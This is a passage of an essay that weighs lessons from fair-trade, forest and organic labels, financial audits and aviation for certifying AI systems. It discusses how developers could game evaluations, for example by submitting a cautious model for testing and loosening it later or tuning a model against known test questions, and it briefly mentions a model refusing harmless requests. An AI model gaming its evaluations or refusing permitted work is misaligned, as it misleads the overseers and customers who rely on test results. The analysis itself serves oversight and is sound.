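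The Mexican and African results are compatible, because closing a road can save elephants without changing the forest cover measured by satellite. Together, they suggest that a label does the most good when it requires specific steps that the company controls and wasn't already taking. For an AI developer, a comparable step might be tightly restricting access to a model's weights.

### Who gains from fair-trade coffee

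Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn (2022), in *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification*, studied every coffee mill in Costa Rica from 1999 to 2014. Weaker producers may have been more likely to seek certification. In interviews, cooperatives most often said that producers turned to Fair Trade when they had trouble selling their coffee any other way. An unknown AI start-up might seek a label for the same reason, so having one isn't always a sign of strength.

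The researchers used changes in the world coffee price to separate the label's effect from such differences. Fair Trade's minimum price matters only when the market price falls below it. If the label works, certified mills' prices and revenue should rise relative to other mills' in exactly those years, and they did. The researchers then used household surveys from 2001 to 2009 to see who received the money. The table shows how incomes changed as an area went from no certified exports to the average share.

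| Group | Share of people working in coffee | Change in average income |
|---|---|---|
| Farm owners and other skilled growers | 33% | 2.2% higher |
| Pickers and other unskilled workers | 61% | No detectable change |
| Traders, hauliers and other intermediaries | 6% | 2.6% lower |

The label moved some money from richer intermediaries to poorer farm owners, but the poorest and largest group gained nothing measurable. These are short-run effects and leave out possible long-term benefits, such as steadier relationships with buyers. Even when a cooperative follows every rule, shoppers can wrongly believe that the extra money reaches the pickers.

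The gains were small partly because certified mills could sell only about 11% of their eligible coffee on Fair Trade terms. de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, explain why this is likely to happen when any producer that meets the standard can join. Let *P* be the extra price for a pound of coffee sold as Fair Trade, *s* the share of certified coffee that finds such a buyer, and *c* the cost of certifying each pound, sold or not. Joining pays as long as

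*s* × *P* > *c*

Suppose *P* is 60 cents and *c* is 6 cents. When half of the certified coffee sells to Fair Trade buyers, a cooperative nets 24 cents a pound. That gain draws in other cooperatives, but the number of buyers stays the same, so *s* falls. When *s* reaches 10%, the expected gain is zero, and the extra money shoppers pay only covers the cost of certification.

De Janvry and colleagues tested this with data from an association of Guatemalan cooperatives and found that expected benefits to producers were close to zero. From 2001 to 2004 the possible premium was about 60 cents a pound, according to Dragusanu and colleagues' summary, but producers received about 10 cents.

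An AI certificate covers every copy of the software a company sells, so unsold stock is not a problem. But if all of a developer's rivals hold the same certificate, the certificate no longer attracts extra customers, so the developer has less reason to spend money earning it properly.

### Residue tests on organic food

Official laboratory tests come closer than most evidence to measuring how often a label is false. Between 2013 and 2015, national authorities took the 1,940 organic and 28,912 conventional food samples that the European Food Safety Authority compared. Laboratories found measurable pesticide residues in 6.5% of the organic samples and 44% of the conventional ones.

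If food falsely sold as organic carried pesticide residues as often as conventional food, and genuine organic food never did, about 15% of the organic samples would have to be false to produce a residue rate of 6.5%. The real share is probably much lower, because genuine organic food can pick up pesticides that drift from a neighbour's field or linger in soil and warehouses. But a producer who cheated by spraying little, or by using only synthetic fertiliser, could pass the test.

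The US Department of Agriculture tested 571 samples of organic fruit and vegetables in 2010 and 2011. It found no pesticide residues in 57% of them and small, permitted traces in another 39%. The remaining 4% exceeded the organic limit, which is 5% of the legal limit for ordinary food. These results are evidence against the idea that organic labels are mostly fake, though they are less informative about animal feed such as Constant's grain.

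### What the reviews add up to

*Is voluntary certification of tropical agricultural commodities achieving sustainability goals* (DeFries and colleagues, 2017) used the strict methods of medical reviews to assess certification of bananas, cocoa, coffee, oil palm and tea. Of more than 2,600 papers screened, only 16 rigorously compared certified small farmers with uncertified ones. Across the 347 outcomes in those 16 papers, certified farmers did better on 34%, worse on 8% and no differently on 58%. The review concluded that labels are neither mere greenwashing nor a cure-all. Most of the cases involved coffee, however, and "no difference" can mean that a study was too small to find one.

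*The effectiveness of agricultural certification in developing countries* (Oya, Schaefer and Skalidou, 2018) drew on 43 quantitative studies of effects, many of them weak. Certified producers received prices about 14% higher and earned about 11% more from the certified crop. The review found no clear gain in their total household income, and wages were lower for workers on certified farms. *Do smallholder farmers benefit from sustainability standards?* (Eva-Marie Meemken, 2020), also a review, was more favourable. It found higher household incomes on average, with large differences between places and crops.

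On this evidence, an AI label would be more likely to produce small, uneven benefits than to be worthless. Studies of carbon offset baselines found much worse results, so an AI scheme that relies on estimating what would otherwise have happened deserves more suspicion than one that checks a concrete practice.

### Why borrow from forests and not from Wi-Fi

Matus and Veale argue that people who design AI certification have often started from the wrong model. Early efforts centred on organisations such as the IEEE, an engineering body known for standards that let devices work together. A laptop that ignores the Wi-Fi standard can't connect, and its owner notices at once, so manufacturers follow the standard with little outside enforcement.

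By contrast, a hiring model runs just as well if its developer collected the training data without permission, and the buyer can't tell. How a developer gathered its data and how much carbon it emitted in training are credence qualities, like the way a logger cut a tree. Matus and Veale expect networking-style standards to fail for these qualities because a company can ignore them without losing anything.

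Matus and Veale also see a likeness in how chocolate and AI products are made. A chocolate bar passes through farms, traders and factories in several countries, and those at the far end of the chain have the least power. An AI product may combine one company's model with another's data and a third's software, while workers in poorer countries label the training examples. Matus and Veale therefore want AI certification to build on the structures of sustainability schemes, particularly those for commodities.

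The argument about enforcement is strong, but the choice of model matters less than it seems. ISO has a long history of technical standards, yet ISO/IEC 42001 already relies on outside certifiers and yearly audits, much as FSC does. AI agents could also become more like laptops if banks let them make payments only with a valid certificate. A developer that skipped certification would then lose business immediately, though the bank would still have to trust the auditor behind the certificate.

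### The case for finance and aviation

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The government would have to approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't look for the auditor who will accept the narrowest audit.

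Finance has a better system for checking auditors than most labels do, but it hasn't solved the problem. Inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. Inspectors deliberately pick some risky audits, so this figure doesn't represent the whole profession. Companies also still pay their own auditors. And a financial auditor can check a company's cash against its bank's records, while no outside party holds a comparable record of a model's safety.

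In aviation, CDEI points to the open exchange of safety information and to rules that specify a result but not how to reach it. Crashes are also public, and investigators usually publish their causes. Aviation is a useful comparison for frontier AI because its market is even more concentrated, with Boeing and Airbus making most large airliners. A regulator that depends on a manufacturer's expertise can end up trusting it too much. The American regulator delegated much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019.

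ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 are voluntary certificates that companies use to win customers, so the record of forest and organic labels is the best guide to how companies might game these certificates. The yearly audits in Illinois are more like financial audits, because the law requires them and a state agency receives the report.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's September 2026 warnings about badly built assessments are useful for testing a scheme, whichever industry it copies. The Center warns that assessors may overlook the mechanisms that create the greatest risk, or neglect the harms that most affect people. FSC does well on the first point in Central Africa, where closing roads tackles hunting. Fair-trade coffee in Costa Rica does badly on the second, because the pickers gained nothing measurable. The Center also thinks New York City's law on hiring tools was probably too narrow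 to change much of what employers do.

### A handful of developers

SCS could lose HVP as a client and still have thousands of others. An auditor that specialises in frontier AI might have half a dozen possible clients, so each has far more power over it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company he is testing. She offers him a job at four times his salary, and he worries that he would lose both the job and any future evaluations if his report were unenthusiastic. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, doesn't cover pending job offers.

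Some assessors depend less on their relationships with developers. In the discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat". Most of Redwood's work doesn't depend on those relationships, unlike the work of a firm whose income comes from audits.

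Having few AI developers to audit could also make it easier to check the auditors. ASI can revisit only a small share of FSC's certificates, but a body overseeing six developers could repeat part of every audit every year. No such body exists yet, so having few developers currently makes gaming easier, because it gives auditors more to lose by being honest. With regular rechecks, the small number of developers could instead make gaming harder.

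### Fast updates and cheap tests

CDEI learned from cybersecurity that a constantly changing product is hard to certify, and that a more detailed certificate generally goes out of date sooner. An AI scheme therefore has to choose between a lasting certificate for a company's procedures and a short-lived one for a particular model.

Rapid change makes gaming easier. A developer can submit a cautious version for testing and loosen it in the next update. Evidence also disappears faster than in forestry, where stumps stay in the ground for years. If a developer withdraws a model and keeps no copy, a later investigator has nothing to examine. A scheme could prevent this by requiring developers to keep every tested version.

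Anyone with permission can repeat an auditor's test on a preserved copy of an AI system for little more than the cost of computing. By contrast, ASI's team spent three days in the field rechecking HVP's gullies. An AI overseer could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests the same afternoon, as the Gujarat backchecks did, more slowly, with smoke readings. This makes it much harder for an auditor to invent results.

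Tests that are easy to repeat also help the applicant. A developer that knows the questions can keep adjusting its model until it passes, while a tea estate can't rehearse an inspection hundreds of times in a few days. Repeatable tests therefore make gaming harder only if the auditor keeps some of the questions secret and changes them regularly.

### Tests that experts can't agree on

Engineers in Gujarat could show that an auditor's report was false because both measured dust in the same units. AI evaluators often lack an agreed measure. Suppose two of them test whether a model would help beginners break into a company's network. One gives volunteers a day and reports that 5% succeeded, while the other gives them a month and reports 40%. Both reports are honest, but a developer that wants the lower figure can hire the first evaluator.

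This makes gaming easier and weakens the remedies. An overseer can't easily punish an auditor for choosing the gentler test if experts disagree about which one is right. Repeating the test doesn't help either, because it will produce the same 5%. CDEI adds that a poorly chosen measure can reward the wrong behaviour. A test that counts refusals, for instance, would favour a model that refuses harmless requests.

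Better methods should narrow these disagreements, but that may take a long time. Researchers still argue about how to measure forest carbon projects, although credits from them have been sold for two decades.

### Harm to outsiders and interests of state

Sustainability labels protect forests and workers more than the people who buy the product, and they survive because some shoppers care about forests and workers. Dragusanu and colleagues cite several studies in which demand for Fair Trade goods was higher and less sensitive to price than demand for ordinary ones. There is no comparable evidence that customers will pay more for an AI model that is less likely to help someone else build a weapon.

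Customers care whether an AI agent leaks their data or makes expensive mistakes, and they will discover some of these failures themselves, so reliability labels are likely to be harder to game than forest labels. Labels for catastrophic risk are likely to be easier to game, because the buyer may never notice a problem and the victims have no contract with anyone involved.

Even buyers who care about certification may have little power to demand it. The European think tank interface points out that carmakers can usually demand extensive certification from their suppliers, whereas big technology companies tend to dictate terms to the start-ups that build on their models. Government purchasing could correct some of this imbalance. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make audits a condition of buying frontier AI, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence.

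Governments also have security interests in AI that they don't have in coffee, because they need to know whether a model could attack their networks. They can demand documents, draw on secret intelligence and punish developers who lie, so a developer would find it much harder to fool a security agency than a shopper.

But a government may want its developers to stay ahead of foreign rivals, which gives it a reason to overlook a fault or keep a bad result quiet. Brundage and colleagues accept that the public may see only a summary or a redacted report, while company boards and sometimes regulators get the full one. A customer with the redacted version would then be relying on a government that may want the developer to succeed, so state involvement could make the public easier to mislead even if it makes officials harder to deceive.
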